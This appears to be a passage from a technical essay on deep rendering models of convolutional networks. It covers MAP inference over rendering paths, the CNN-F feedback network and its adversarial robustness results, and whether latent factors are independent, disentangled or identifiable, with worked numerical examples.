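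The feature maps before pooling contain information about both position and match strength. In the example they are (0, 0.50, 0) for class A and (0, 0.46, 0.14) for class B, which show the winning position, how well it fits and how close the alternatives came. A measurement of the feature maps may therefore find information about position that the final activations lack, and about match strength that the path lacks. It matters which of these an experiment examined, because the 2015 argument for disentangling concerns the path, while the network's activations are much easier to measure.

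### What a single path hides

MAP inference reports "class A, position 2, on" for the four-pixel image however noisy the image is. The odds behind that answer vary a great deal. At position 2, the matches for the two classes are 1.00 and 0.96, so the odds in favour of class A are e^(0.04/σ²) to 1:

| Noise variance σ² | Odds of A to B at position 2 | Probability of the winning path |
|---|---|---|
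| 0.01 | About 55 to 1 | 98 percent |
| 0.05 | About 2 to 1 | 69 percent |

The class scores preserve some of this uncertainty. If the noise variance σ² is known, a softmax of 0.50/σ² and 0.46/σ² recovers the odds between the best paths for the two classes. The scores omit the other paths within each class, such as class B at position 3, and including them can change the answer. For example, if the best path for class A has probability 0.4 and class B has two paths with probability 0.3 each, MAP inference chooses class A, although class B is more probable overall.

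The problem grows with the length of the path. Suppose a level has 27 by 27 locations, and each location's best setting independently has a 99 percent chance of being right. The chance that all 729 are right is 0.99⁷²⁹, or about 0.07 percent, and on average about seven will be wrong. The winning path is still more probable than any other single path, and most of its entries are trustworthy. But it doesn't show which entries are doubtful, which anyone using it to explain an image would need to know.

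Patel and colleagues justify choosing one path by assuming that there is almost no noise. This may be reasonable for clean, synthetic images, but in the 2015 paper they give fog and night-time scenes as cases where passing on only the leading hypothesis may be a poor strategy. They also warn that the training method built on single paths tends to confuse signal with noise, because each update treats the inferred path as certain.

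As a remedy, it proposes a temperature setting that moves inference gradually from taking the maximum to adding up all the possibilities. For a single switch, adding up "on" and "off" replaces max(u, 0) with ln(1 + eᵘ), a smooth curve that never reaches zero. The 2016 paper leaves a soft training method of this kind for later. Nguyen and colleagues restrict their unsupervised training to the zero-noise limit because they found the general case too complicated. The main papers on rendering models therefore say much more about the best path than about how far to trust it.

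### Alternating the two passes in CNN-F

Huang and colleagues put the downward pass to work in CNN-F, short for convolutional neural network with feedback. They look for a label, a set of latent variables and a set of image features that are self-consistent, meaning that each is the most probable value given the other two. The procedure has five steps:

1. A few convolutional layers turn the image into features.
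2. An ordinary upward pass with ReLU and max-pooling gives a first set of class scores and latent variables.
3. A downward pass through the DGM uses these to generate its own version of the features.
4. The network moves its current features part of the way towards the generated ones. In the main experiments, it moves them by a tenth of the difference.
5. Another upward pass updates the class scores and latent variables, and the process returns to step 3.

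From the second upward pass onwards, CNN-F uses modified operations that check the sign of the generated features. Where the sign is negative, the ReLU responds to negative matches and the pooling takes the minimum. This takes less computation than tracking every pattern of signs, because the network estimates the signs from its previous answer. The downward pass also starts from the scores of all the classes, so a class that scores just below the top one still has some influence.

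Self-consistency is weaker than MAP inference, though. In the two-pixel example, class A is the best class if the spot is in the first place, and the first place is best if the class is A. Updating the class and the place in turn would therefore never move from this answer to class B in the second place, which has the higher score. Feedback can correct a mistake only if the first answer is close enough to the right one.

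Huang and colleagues tested CNN-F against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image chosen to make a classifier fail. They trained CNN-F and a standard network on attacked CIFAR-10 images, then tested both with several kinds of attack that could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. Under the most damaging attack, accuracy was 48.9 percent for CNN-F and 42.3 percent for the standard network. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the figures were 79.6 and 77.1 percent. CNN-F also had additional training objectives, including reconstructing clean features from attacked images, so the gain may not come from the feedback alone.

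Later work gives reason for caution about such gains. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine defences that adjust the image or the network while classifying. CNN-F was not among them. The reported accuracy was too high for all nine, and none significantly improved on the best conventional models. One fell from a reported 69.7 percent to 33.7 percent. These defences are hard to test partly because attacks usually follow the network's gradients, which are hard to compute through many rounds of inference. Huang and colleagues had noticed this problem with CNN-F, so they also attacked its first pass and used attacks that don't rely on its gradients.

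Much the same happened with diffusion models, image generators that can clean up an image before a classifier sees it. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), early results rivalled those from training on attacked images, but a more thorough evaluation found that the early results had overestimated the benefit. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) adds that cleaning seldom restores the network's original response and more often smooths the disturbance. This matters for interpreting CNN-F, because Huang and colleagues attribute its robustness partly to feedback that restores the clean image.

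Work on predictive coding continues the broader idea of inference by repeated feedback. In this theory, the brain compares what it expects to sense with what it senses and corrects the difference. *Deep Recurrence for Dynamical Segmentation Models* (2025) reports that this kind of feedback helps a network outline objects in noisy images and learn from few examples. *Bidirectional predictive coding* (2025) combines generation and classification in one network and finds better robustness to unfamiliar data. These networks don't infer the switches and shifts of a rendering path, but they face a similar demand. *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) points out that they must keep enough information to reconstruct their input, whereas a classifier that only works upwards can discard it.

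## Whether the factors on the path vary independently

Patel and colleagues describe the parts of the inferred path as nearly independent, which could mean any of three things. The factors could be independent in the prior, so that the model draws the position without regard to the class. They could be independent in the posterior, so that for a given image, learning the class would not change the probability of each position. Or they could be separately adjustable, so that changing one entry of the path changes only one visible property. A model can have some of these properties without the others, and the four-pixel model has only two.

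### Independence as an assumption

In the 2015 and 2016 models, the factors are independent in the prior by assumption. In the 2016 paper, Patel and colleagues call this independence "merely a convenience for the development" and add that the nuisance can depend on the class. This is a fair description for the one-layer model, because the score of each setting already includes the log-probabilities of the class and the position. Replacing these with the log-probability of the combination would let the two depend on each other. Finding the maximum would be no harder, although the layer would no longer be an ordinary convolution.

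Dependence between levels is harder to handle, because the upward pass settles the fine choices first and so can't use a prior that ties them to coarse choices that haven't been made yet. The DGM avoids this problem by giving its prior a special form. All the dependence comes from the numbers b, which are learned, so training determines how much there is. If every b is zero, all the paths for a class are equally probable, and the switches and shifts are independent again.

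Nguyen and colleagues compared the two models on CIFAR-10:

| | Error with 1,000 labels | Error with 50,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| DRM | 27.67% | 5.75% |
| DGM without the path penalty | 24.88% | 5.57% |
| DGM with the path penalty | 24.48% | 5.35% |

With few labels, most of the improvement came without the penalty that favours probable paths. But the DGM has its biases in both rows and differs from the DRM in other ways too, so these figures can't isolate the effect of dependence.

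They also derive a theoretical limit on how much worse the model can do on new images than on its training images. This limit grows with the number of paths that produce realistic pictures, which dependence should reduce. But the limit is very loose. For ten classes and 50,000 images, their informal version of the formula gives more than 13 even if only one path produces realistic pictures, while an error rate can't exceed 1. They acknowledge that the number of paths is usually large.

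Neither group thinks real factors are independent, so they disagree mainly about whether treating them as independent is a worthwhile approximation. The 2015 paper's stronger claim that the factors "vary independently in the world" is therefore hard to accept.

### The comparison with independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) starts from a problem like this one. Two people speak at once, with signals s₁ and s₂, and two microphones record different mixtures:

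x₁ = s₁ + 0.5 s₂

x₂ = 0.5 s₁ + s₂

Anyone who knew these weights could recover the first voice as (x₁ − 0.5 x₂) / 0.75. ICA doesn't have them, so it searches for the weights that make the recovered signals as independent as possible over the whole recording.

Patel and colleagues compare their model to ICA. The comparison holds for the prior, since both models assume that hidden causes arise independently and then mix. It also holds for part of the mixing, because the rendering model, like ICA, is linear when the switches and shifts are fixed. Each pixel is then a weighted sum of the entries in the class template.

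However, the switches and shifts that determine the weights are themselves hidden causes. In ICA, when the first speaker gets louder, the recording changes by the same amount whatever the second speaker is doing, whereas in the four-pixel model, moving the object one place right changes the pixels differently for class A than for class B. Basic ICA also has as many recordings as sources and no noise, so once the weights are known, only one set of signals fits the recordings. A rendering path has more entries than the image has pixels, and several paths can fit the same image equally well.

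The training objectives differ as well. ICA explicitly rewards independence among the components it recovers. Generative training of the DRM does something similar, because the data are more probable if the inferred entries follow the independent prior. After the discriminative relaxation, the objective depends only on predicting the class labels, so it doesn't reward independence among the switches and shifts. The networks that Patel and colleagues wanted to explain are trained discriminatively, so the comparison with ICA gives little reason to expect independent factors in them. Even with generative training, independence may not be enough to determine the factors uniquely.

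### Independent causes become correlated

In the four-pixel model, class A has the template (0.6, 0.8) and class B has (0.8, 0.6). Suppose both classes and all three positions are equally probable, the switch is on, the noise variance is 0.05, and the image is (0.3, 0.8, 0.3, 0). The bright second pixel could be the right half of class A at position 1 or the left half of class B at position 2. Both of these settings match the image with a score of 0.82, while the swapped pairings score 0.72. Since all the templates have the same length, the odds between a good pairing and a swapped one are e^(0.10/0.05), or about 7.4 to 1. The posterior is:

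| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Class B | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Position 3 has a negligible probability. Learning that the object is at position 1 raises the probability of class A from 50 to 88 percent, so class and position are not independent in this posterior. If they were, all four entries would be 0.25. The dependence was absent from the prior and arises because class and position jointly determine the pixels, so evidence about one affects what the other must be to explain the image.

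MAP inference must select one of the two tied paths. It selects class A at position 1 if the first pixel rises from 0.30 to 0.31, and class B at position 2 if the third pixel rises by that amount instead. A brightness difference of 0.01 can therefore change both entries of the path.

The low noise that Patel and colleagues assume doesn't help with this image. At a variance of 0.01, the swapped pairings almost vanish, so class and position become almost perfectly correlated. Low noise does help with an unambiguous image such as (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0), because hardly any uncertainty is left to correlate.

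Switches behave similarly. Suppose two patches can each add 0.8 to a pixel whose observed value is 0.8. With the same noise variance of 0.05 and even odds on each switch, the two settings with exactly one switch on each have a posterior probability of about 50 percent. The switches are strongly dependent, because if one is on, the other is almost certainly off. Patel and colleagues omitted this crowding-out effect from the prior for simplicity. Full Bayesian inference would restore it, but the upward pass sets each switch separately, so it turns both on.

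The factors can still be independent across a collection of images. If the images come from the model, averaging their posteriors gives back the prior, in which class and position are independent. The average posterior for real photographs may not match the prior, because it can reflect both correlations in the world and errors in the model.

### Changing one thing at a time

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, formally defined separate adjustability. Their example is a grid containing one object, which can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour. If the object leaves the grid on one side, it comes back on the opposite side, and the colours form a circle. Any change can be undone or followed by another, so the changes form a mathematical group. This group splits into three subgroups, one for each kind of change.

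Let w be the state of the world and f(w) the representation computed from its image. The representation is disentangled, with respect to a particular split of the group, if it meets three conditions:

1. Each change g to the world has a counterpart that acts on the representation.
2. Changing the world and then computing the representation gives the same result as computing it first and then applying the counterpart: f(g·w) = g·f(w).
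3. The representation splits into parts, and each subgroup changes only its own part.

One solution represents the horizontal position in a grid with N columns as a point on a circle, at an angle of 360x/N degrees for column x. Vertical position and colour each have their own circle. Moving the object one column to the right rotates the first point by 360/N degrees and leaves the other two unchanged.

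The definition doesn't depend on how often each combination occurs. This representation would still be disentangled if red objects were nearly always on the left. A part can also have many entries, so a representation doesn't need to store position in a single number.

Some changes can't be separated from each other. Turning an object 90 degrees around one axis and then 90 degrees around another gives a different result if the order is reversed. Under this definition, rotations around the three axes must therefore share one part, although that part can still be separate from colour. Training can't give a path a disentangled entry for each axis of a freely turning object.

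The four-pixel model meets the definition if the image is clear and its edges wrap around like those of the grid. Moving the object changes the position entry, and swapping class A for class B changes the class entry. The same model gave a correlated posterior for the ambiguous image.

### Moving an object with fine detail

Deeper models are harder to adjust in this way. In the DGM's layer equation, every switch and translation variable belongs to a fixed location in the coarser image.

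A small example shows what happens when an object moves. The coarse image h₁ has four locations, and the finer image h₀ has eight pixels. Each coarse location draws one dot in the first or second of its two pixels, depending on whether a fine shift is 0 or 1. The level above places the values 0.6 and 0.8 side by side in h₁, starting at location 1 or 2 depending on its own translation variable, the coarse shift.

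| | Coarse shift | Fine switches | Fine shifts | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | on, on, off, off | 0, 1, 0, 0 | (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Only the coarse shift changed | 1 | on, on, off, off | 0, 1, 0, 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Object moved intact | 1 | off, on, on, off | 0, 0, 1, 0 | (0, 0, 0.6, 0, 0, 0.8, 0, 0) |

In the second row, the coarse shift moves the values 0.6 and 0.8 to locations 2 and 3, but the fine variables don't move with them. The switch at location 3 is off, so the second dot disappears. The first dot gets the second dot's fine shift. Moving the object intact takes five changes to the path, or four if the switch at the empty location 1 stays on. This small model can't move the object by a single pixel, because no path draws 0.6 at pixel 2 and 0.8 at pixel 5.

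Changing the coarse shift would be enough if all the fine switches were on and all the fine shifts were 0. It is not enough because of the fine detail, which the lower levels are there to describe.

Moving the whole object changes several entries on the path, though a person would call it one change. The definition allows this, because the part for position may have many entries. But the same entries also describe the object's shape, which is a more serious problem. For example, the fine shift at location 2 changes when the whole object moves, and it also changes from 1 to 0 when the two dots in the original picture are one pixel closer together. That entry therefore can't belong to position alone or to shape alone.

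Size raises the same difficulty. *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) puts changes of size in a separate subgroup from changes of position. But the path has no entry for size, so making an object larger would generally require new switches and shifts in many places.

A defender of the path could split the group differently. If the fine shift at location 2 counts as a separate factor, each shift gets its own part of the group, and the path can pass almost automatically. Higgins and colleagues recognise that a group may have several splits, some of them unnatural or useless. They assume that a useful one is given and suggest that an agent could discover it by acting on the world. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) makes the stronger claim that such interaction is necessary.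 Someone who pushes a cup across a table has good reason to treat "the cup moves" as one factor, and much less reason to choose "the patch at location 2 shifts".

A model could avoid the problem by recording fine choices relative to the coarse patch they belong to, so that moving the patch would also move its details. The DGM doesn't do this because its designers wanted to reproduce max-pooling, which works on windows at fixed places in the image.

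### When the real factors are correlated

Independent variation may also be the wrong test for the factors on the path. Suppose a dataset contains only class A at position 1 and class B at position 2, equally often. A model that represents class and position separately, with an independent prior, gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25, so half the pictures it generates never occur in the data. It could fit better by using one variable to choose between the two real pictures and leaving the other variable unused. Each real picture would then have a probability of 0.5, and a set of 100 pictures would be 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable as before. Training for the best fit therefore favours the model that entangles class and position.

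In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) prove that if the true factors are continuous and correlated, and the model has a fixed prior under which its latent variables are independent, then a model that fits the data perfectly must be entangled. In their example, foot length and body height rise together, so a model might use one variable for overall size, even though a person can easily imagine one changing without the other.

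They also trained 4,260 models to see what happens in practice. Most were variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of numbers and reconstruct it from that list. One experiment used computer-generated scenes in which object size was strongly correlated with viewing angle. Even the best of 180 models by disentanglement score mixed size and angle in two of its variables. One variable followed the main correlation, and the other captured the smaller deviations from it.

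The theorem doesn't apply directly to rendering models, whose latent variables are mostly discrete and whose prior probabilities can be learned. But the example with two pictures shows that generative training tends to have the same effect on a model with an independent prior. The DGM could reduce this effect by assigning low probability to certain combinations of coarse and fine choices. An ordinary classifier isn't trained to match the distribution of images, so the result doesn't show what its path would contain.

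This problem does not show up in the usual test data. Träuble and colleagues point out that the factors are perfectly independent in most popular disentanglement datasets, including a small version of the toy photographs. In ordinary photographs, the kind of object and the viewing angle are often related.

*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) proposes a weaker requirement, that every combination of values should be possible, however rare. Cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow can stand on sand. The training method forms all the combinations of values that it finds in a batch of images and applies a penalty that depends on how far each is from the nearest real example. If two variables take the pairs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the missing pair (0, 1) is 1 away from its nearest neighbour. A single example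 there would reduce the penalty to zero, even if such examples were very rare. To keep the method practical, the penalty is applied to two variables at a time. The method improved one disentanglement score by up to 61 percent relative to earlier methods.

*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) gives a causal argument for the same requirement. It proves that the parts of a disentangled representation must allow all combinations of their values, even if a hidden common cause makes them correlated. The proof assumes that the common cause never makes any value impossible. A missing combination can therefore show that a representation is entangled, but having all the combinations doesn't prove that it is disentangled.

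Both kinds of rendering prior easily meet this requirement. The DRM can draw any combination of choices that each have nonzero probability. The DGM's softmax never gives a path zero probability, so the model can make an eye without a head improbable but still possible. But this is a property of the prior, and many combinations may still not appear among the paths inferred from real images.

Another approach is to require independence only among cases that are alike in some respect. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, consider data about people's movements, labeled by activity and person. If one person runs more than another, knowing the activity gives some information about the person. Forcing the parts of the representation for activity and person to be independent then destroys information about at least one of them.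 Requiring independence only within each activity avoids this, unless people also tend to do different subtypes of the same activity, such as strolling and brisk walking. Hu and Chen therefore find these subtypes by clustering and require independence within each one. On seven datasets, their method was on average 7.8 percent more accurate than the best alternative, but it needs labels for the attributes.

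Conditional independence fits a rendering path better than full independence does. Given that there is a head, whether an eye is visible might be roughly independent of whether the mouth is. The simplified DGM of Huang, Gornet and colleagues samples the switches at each level separately, given the coarser image. Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* that many methods impose independence assumptions that don't match how the data arose.

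Another test, which doesn't rely on statistics, is whether parts from different images can be combined. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) describes a training objective that rewards valid combinations and doesn't penalise correlations. When the researchers correlated up to three pairs of factors, one of their disentanglement scores fell from 0.84 to about 0.80, less than the variation between training runs. A rendering path could be tested the same way, by combining coarse choices from one image with fine choices from another. In the eight-pixel example, combining the coarse shift of the moved object with the fine choices of the original left only one of the two dots.

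## Whether training recovers the factors a person would name

Even if every entry on a rendering path varied independently of the others, the entries might not stand for shape, position or anything else with a name, because the model may not be identifiable. A model is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions determine its latent factors uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as swapping the labels "left" and "right".

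### Two codings for the same four pictures

Suppose a row of four pixels contains either a bar, which lights two neighbouring pixels, or a dot, which lights one. One fair coin decides the shape, and another decides whether it appears in the left or right half. We can replace shape with a new variable X, "shape XOR position", which is 0 for a bar on the left or a dot on the right, and 1 for a bar on the right or a dot on the left.

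| Picture | Shape | Position | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | bar (0) | left (0) | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | bar (0) | right (1) | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | dot (1) | left (0) | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | dot (1) | right (1) | 0 |

X and position are also independent fair coins, and together they determine the picture. But X = 0 means "a bar on the left or a dot on the right", which few people would call a single visual property.

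A one-layer rendering model with two binary variables has a free template for every pair of values. There are 24 ways to assign four pictures to the four pairs. Swapping the two variables, or the two values of either variable, only relabels a coding. These swaps account for a factor of eight, which leaves three different codings: shape with position, X with position, and shape with X, where X is the remaining way to split the pictures into two groups of two. Under each coding, the model stores the same four templates and draws each a quarter of the time, so every image has the same probability under all three. More data or better training therefore can't favour one coding over the others.

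*Robust Deep Mixture Models* (2026) notes that the data never fix the order of the component labels in a finite mixture model. This is harmless if the labels only name clusters, but in a rendering model each label is a whole path, and reshuffling the paths can turn shape into another factor. *Deep Gaussian Mixture Models* (2017) found "serious identifiability issues" in an earlier deep mixture model of natural images, one that Patel and colleagues describe as closely related to their own.

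Shape and position would be easier to recover if their values were not equally likely. If 70 percent of the objects are bars and 60 percent are on the left, X, the XOR of shape and position, is 0 for 70 percent of the objects on the left but only 30 percent of those on the right. X and position are then dependent, so a model with an independent prior fits better with shape and position than with X and position. Yeredor (2010), in *Independent Component Analysis Over Galois Fields*, proved the general rule for such mixtures, of which XOR is the simplest: the sources are identifiable if and only if none of them is uniform. In deriving a standard network layer, however, Patel and colleagues assume that classes and nuisance values are uniform, so only the switches, which are mostly off, have the helpful bias.

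### Templates that must be shifted copies

Convolution adds a more useful restriction, because it requires the templates for a class to be shifted copies of each other. The bar on the right is the bar on the left moved by two pixels, and the same goes for the dot. If X is the class, the templates for X = 0 are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), and no shift turns one into the other. A model with this restriction therefore can't reproduce the pictures using X as its class.

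The coding by shape and X is harder to exclude. X would have to act as the shift, moving the bar to the right but the dot to the left. A shift cannot do this in an ordinary row, but it can if the edges wrap around. The model could then store the dot's template in the right half, and a shift of two pixels would bring it back to the left. The shift variable would record how far each shape has moved from its stored position, which can differ between shapes. The restriction therefore constrains what counts as a shape more than what counts as a position.

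It helps much less with pose or lighting, because turning a toy or moving a lamp does not simply shift a pattern. For these cases, the general DRMM requires only that each nuisance value apply the same matrix to every class, which can be a very weak constraint. Suppose the class templates are (1, 0) for X = 0 and (0, 1) for X = 1. The matrix for "left" can have the left-hand bar and the left-hand dot as its columns, while the matrix for "right" has the right-hand dot and the right-hand bar. Each matrix then stores two finished pictures, and the model reproduces the XOR coding exactly.

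The same construction works with any number of classes, provided the class templates have at least that many entries. In the earlier parameter count, with ten classes and a coarsest image of ten entries, a single level of free matrices could store ten unrelated pictures for each nuisance value. The models that researchers trained cannot do this because they build their matrices from small shifted templates. But these models spread pose over many switches and shifts, and restricting the matrices to shifted templates gives no reason to expect any of those switches or shifts to correspond to azimuth.

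### Rotating continuous factors

Continuous factors have a similar problem. Let size and brightness be independent, each following a bell curve of the same width, and define:

u₁ = (size + brightness) / √2

u₂ = (size − brightness) / √2

The joint distribution of size and brightness is round, so rotating the axes leaves it unchanged. The new variables are therefore also independent and have the same distributions as the original ones. A generator that first converts them back to size and brightness produces exactly the same images. But increasing u₁ alone makes the object larger and brighter.

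Ordinary independent component analysis avoids this by allowing only linear mixing and at most one bell-shaped source. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, showed that a flexible generator removes this protection for any continuous distribution. Their construction has four steps:

1. Convert each factor to its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1.
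2. Convert each percentile to the corresponding point on a standard bell curve.
3. Rotate the result so that every new variable mixes all the old ones.
4. Reverse the first two conversions.

For example, two uniform factors with the values 0.84 and 0.50 become 1 and 0 when converted to a standard normal distribution. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives 0.71 and 0.71, which convert back to 0.76 and 0.76. If the first factor falls to 0.50, both new variables fall to 0.50. The new pair has the same distribution as the original pair.

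Since the angle is arbitrary, there are infinitely many such replacements. Two models can therefore generate identical data, and any method trained only on images must learn a representation that is entangled with respect to at least one of them. The theorem assumes at least two continuous factors, an independent prior and no restriction on the generator. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent priors. They conclude that disentangling requires assumptions about both the model and the data, not that it is hopeless in practice. The theorem doesn't cover switches and shifts, which are discrete, but the XOR example shows the same failure for them.

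### How much the random seed mattered

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, combining six training methods, six strengths of the penalty meant to encourage disentangling, seven datasets and 50 random seeds. All the models had the same architecture and ten latent variables. The datasets, including a small version of the toy photographs, came with known factors, so the researchers could compute six disentanglement scores for each model.

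On average, the choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variance in these scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A run with a poor setting often beat one with a good setting because of its seed.

The researchers also tested whether settings chosen with the help of labels would transfer. They picked the best-scoring settings for one seed and compared a model trained with those settings and a new seed with a randomly chosen model. The table shows how often the chosen settings did at least as well:

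| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Measures that don't need labels, such as reconstruction error, showed no clear relationship with disentanglement, so someone without labels would have no reliable way to tell which training runs had succeeded. Higher disentanglement scores also didn't reliably help a classifier learn from fewer examples.

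For each image, a variational autoencoder gives a range of probable values for every latent variable. The penalties made random draws from these ranges uncorrelated. But people usually use the centres of the ranges as the representation, and for most methods the centres became more correlated as the penalty increased. MAP inference also picks one best value for each entry in a rendering path, so the entries need not be independent even if draws from the model's full posteriors are.

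These experiments did not include rendering models, which have more built-in structure. A comparable test would be to train the same rendering model from several random starts and check whether the paths describe images the same way each time.

### Time, pairs and sparse effects

Nonlinear independent component analysis can become identifiable with an auxiliary variable observed with each image, such as the recording session or the time. The factors must be independent within each session, and their distributions must change between sessions. Suppose size and brightness both have variance 1 in the first session, and the variance of size rises to 4 in the second. The rotated variables u₁ and u₂ are uncorrelated in the first session but have a correlation of 0.6 in the second. Requiring independence in every session therefore rules them out. Locatello and colleagues consider temporal structure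 especially promising because of such results.

Pairs of images can help in a similar way if the two images differ in only one factor. For the bar and the dot, the number of latent variables that change is:

| What differs within the pair | Shape, position | X, position | Shape, X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Shape only | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A model that explains each pair with the fewest changed factors will learn shape and position if its training data include both pairs that differ only in shape and pairs that differ only in position. Pairs that differ only in position are not enough, because shape and X would also fit them. Ordinary video consists mostly of such pairs, since objects move far more often than they turn into other objects.

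Other results use neither side information nor pairs. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) proves that the latent space and the generator are both identifiable if the prior is a mixture of Gaussians and the generator is piecewise affine, as ReLU networks are. However, this model class includes the standard variational autoencoder with a single round Gaussian prior. Its latent space can still be rotated without changing the distribution of images, since a rotation followed by a ReLU network is still piecewise affine. So identifying a latent space in this sense does not generally determine its axes. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) builds on a result that recovers only a quantized version of each factor, such as the interval its value falls in, but allows correlated factors and any smooth, invertible generator.

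According to *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026), discrete latent models can be identifiable up to the order of the variables alone, even if the observations depend on them in highly nonlinear ways. The framework relies on sparse connections, meaning that each observation depends on only some of the latent variables. In the four pictures, pixels 1 and 3 depend only on position. Sparsity counts against coding the pictures by shape and X, because those pixels would then depend on both variables. It doesn't rule out coding them by X and position, because no pixel depends on shape alone.

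*Deep Discrete Encoders* (2025) proves identifiability one layer at a time for models with several layers of discrete latent variables, which resemble the levels of a rendering path. A generalised version of the proof assumes the number of latent variables is known and starts from an observed variable with only one latent parent. Photographs rarely contain a pixel that depends only on pose or only on lighting, since each affects most of the pixels on an object.

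### Factors with orthogonal effects

*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) defines factors by how they act on the image instead of how often their values occur. Its criteria identify groups of latent variables even if several latent settings produce the same image, as happens with rendering paths. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) develops one version of this idea, assuming that a smooth, invertible function turns a few continuous factors into an image and that the factors have orthogonal effects at every point.

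An example is a bright bar in a long row of dark pixels. Moving the bar slightly to the right dims the pixel at its left end and brightens the one at its right end, a change of (−1, 1). Increasing its half-width brightens both, a change of (1, 1). The dot product of these changes is −1 + 1 = 0, so the effects of centre and half-width are orthogonal. If the left end specifies the bar's position instead, increasing the half-width brightens only the right-hand pixel, a change of (0, 2). The dot product with (−1, 1) is then 2, so the effects of position and half-width are not orthogonal.

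Orthogonality alone can't distinguish centre and half-width from the two ends of the bar, because moving either end changes only the pixel at that end. Simon and colleagues therefore add the assumption that all combinations of factor values are possible within a bounded range. Suppose the centre ranges from 40 to 60 and the half-width from 5 to 15, in every combination. The left end can be as far right as 55 and the right end as far right as 75, but not both at once, since the centre would then be at 65. Centre and half-width therefore meet both assumptions, while the two ends meet only the first. In a dataset where the ends varied freely, the ends would be the factors that met both, even if people still preferred to talk about width.

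Simon and colleagues prove that orthogonality makes the factors identifiable if they are independent and at most one is Gaussian. They also prove that orthogonality is enough for dependent factors if all combinations of them are present. In both cases, the model recovers each factor up to a possibly nonlinear change of scale, and the order of the factors remains arbitrary.

The proof compares two models that meet the assumptions and produce the same images. At each point, the map from one model's factors to the other's can only rotate the factors and stretch each one. When the factors fill a box, the map must also send corners to corners and edges to edges. Along each edge, the rotation can then only swap or flip axes.

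The proof needs a further condition, which the abstract omits, to extend this from the edges to the interior. The changes in the effects as each factor varies alone, taken to all orders, must determine the changes when several factors vary together. The functions must also be analytic, a strong form of smoothness. The theorems therefore cover fewer generators than orthogonality alone would suggest.

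The work of Simon and colleagues is compatible with the 2019 theorem, although they present their work as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentangling is impossible. The theorem places no restriction on the generator and was meant to show that some restriction is necessary.

The test of the theory used 720 normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that can compute the exact probability of each data point. The data had three, six or nine factors, either independent or dependent, and came from two kinds of generator. Half the models had a penalty that encouraged orthogonal effects. All fitted the data about equally well, but those without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors. With six independent factors, the average correlation between true and recovered factors was 0.71 without the penalty and 0.96 with it. Two kinds of variational autoencoder reached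 0.82 and 0.89.

These are good results, but the data were constructed to satisfy the assumptions, and the results don't show that photographs satisfy them too. Training also became less reliable with nine factors, where a model could get stuck in a solution that was orthogonal locally but distorted overall. The penalty also requires a full matrix of derivatives at every training step, which takes too much computation for images.

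Variational autoencoders tend towards orthogonal effects because they normally treat the uncertainty in each latent variable separately. In an experiment on computer-generated images, Simon and colleagues gave them a more flexible description of uncertainty, which removes this tendency. One disentanglement score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on simple two-dimensional shapes and from 0.53 to 0.18 on three-dimensional scenes. The drop supports their explanation, although the more flexible model may also have been harder to train in other ways.

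### Disentangling around a single image

Cunningham (2026), in *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA*, argues that a global generative model is unnecessary because studying the images close to a given image is enough to understand what can vary in it. The method needs a probability density for the data and a way to measure distances between nearby images. A trained network can supply the distances, for example by treating two images as close if their features are close.

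From the chosen image, the method follows the shortest paths outward in every direction and uses distances along them as local coordinates. It then rotates the axes until the second derivatives of the log-probability contain no interaction between coordinates. This is a necessary condition for independence, but not a sufficient one. The matrix to diagonalise, called the disentanglement tensor, is:

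D = ∇² log ρ − Ric / 3

Here ρ is the density relative to the chosen distances, ∇² denotes second derivatives, and Ric is a correction for curvature, which is zero in flat space. For example, a matrix with rows (−2, 1) and (1, −2) has axes (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues −1 and −3. The axes are unique up to order and sign because the eigenvalues differ. If the eigenvalues are equal, as they are for a round bell curve, every rotation works equally well, so the axes are again ambiguous.

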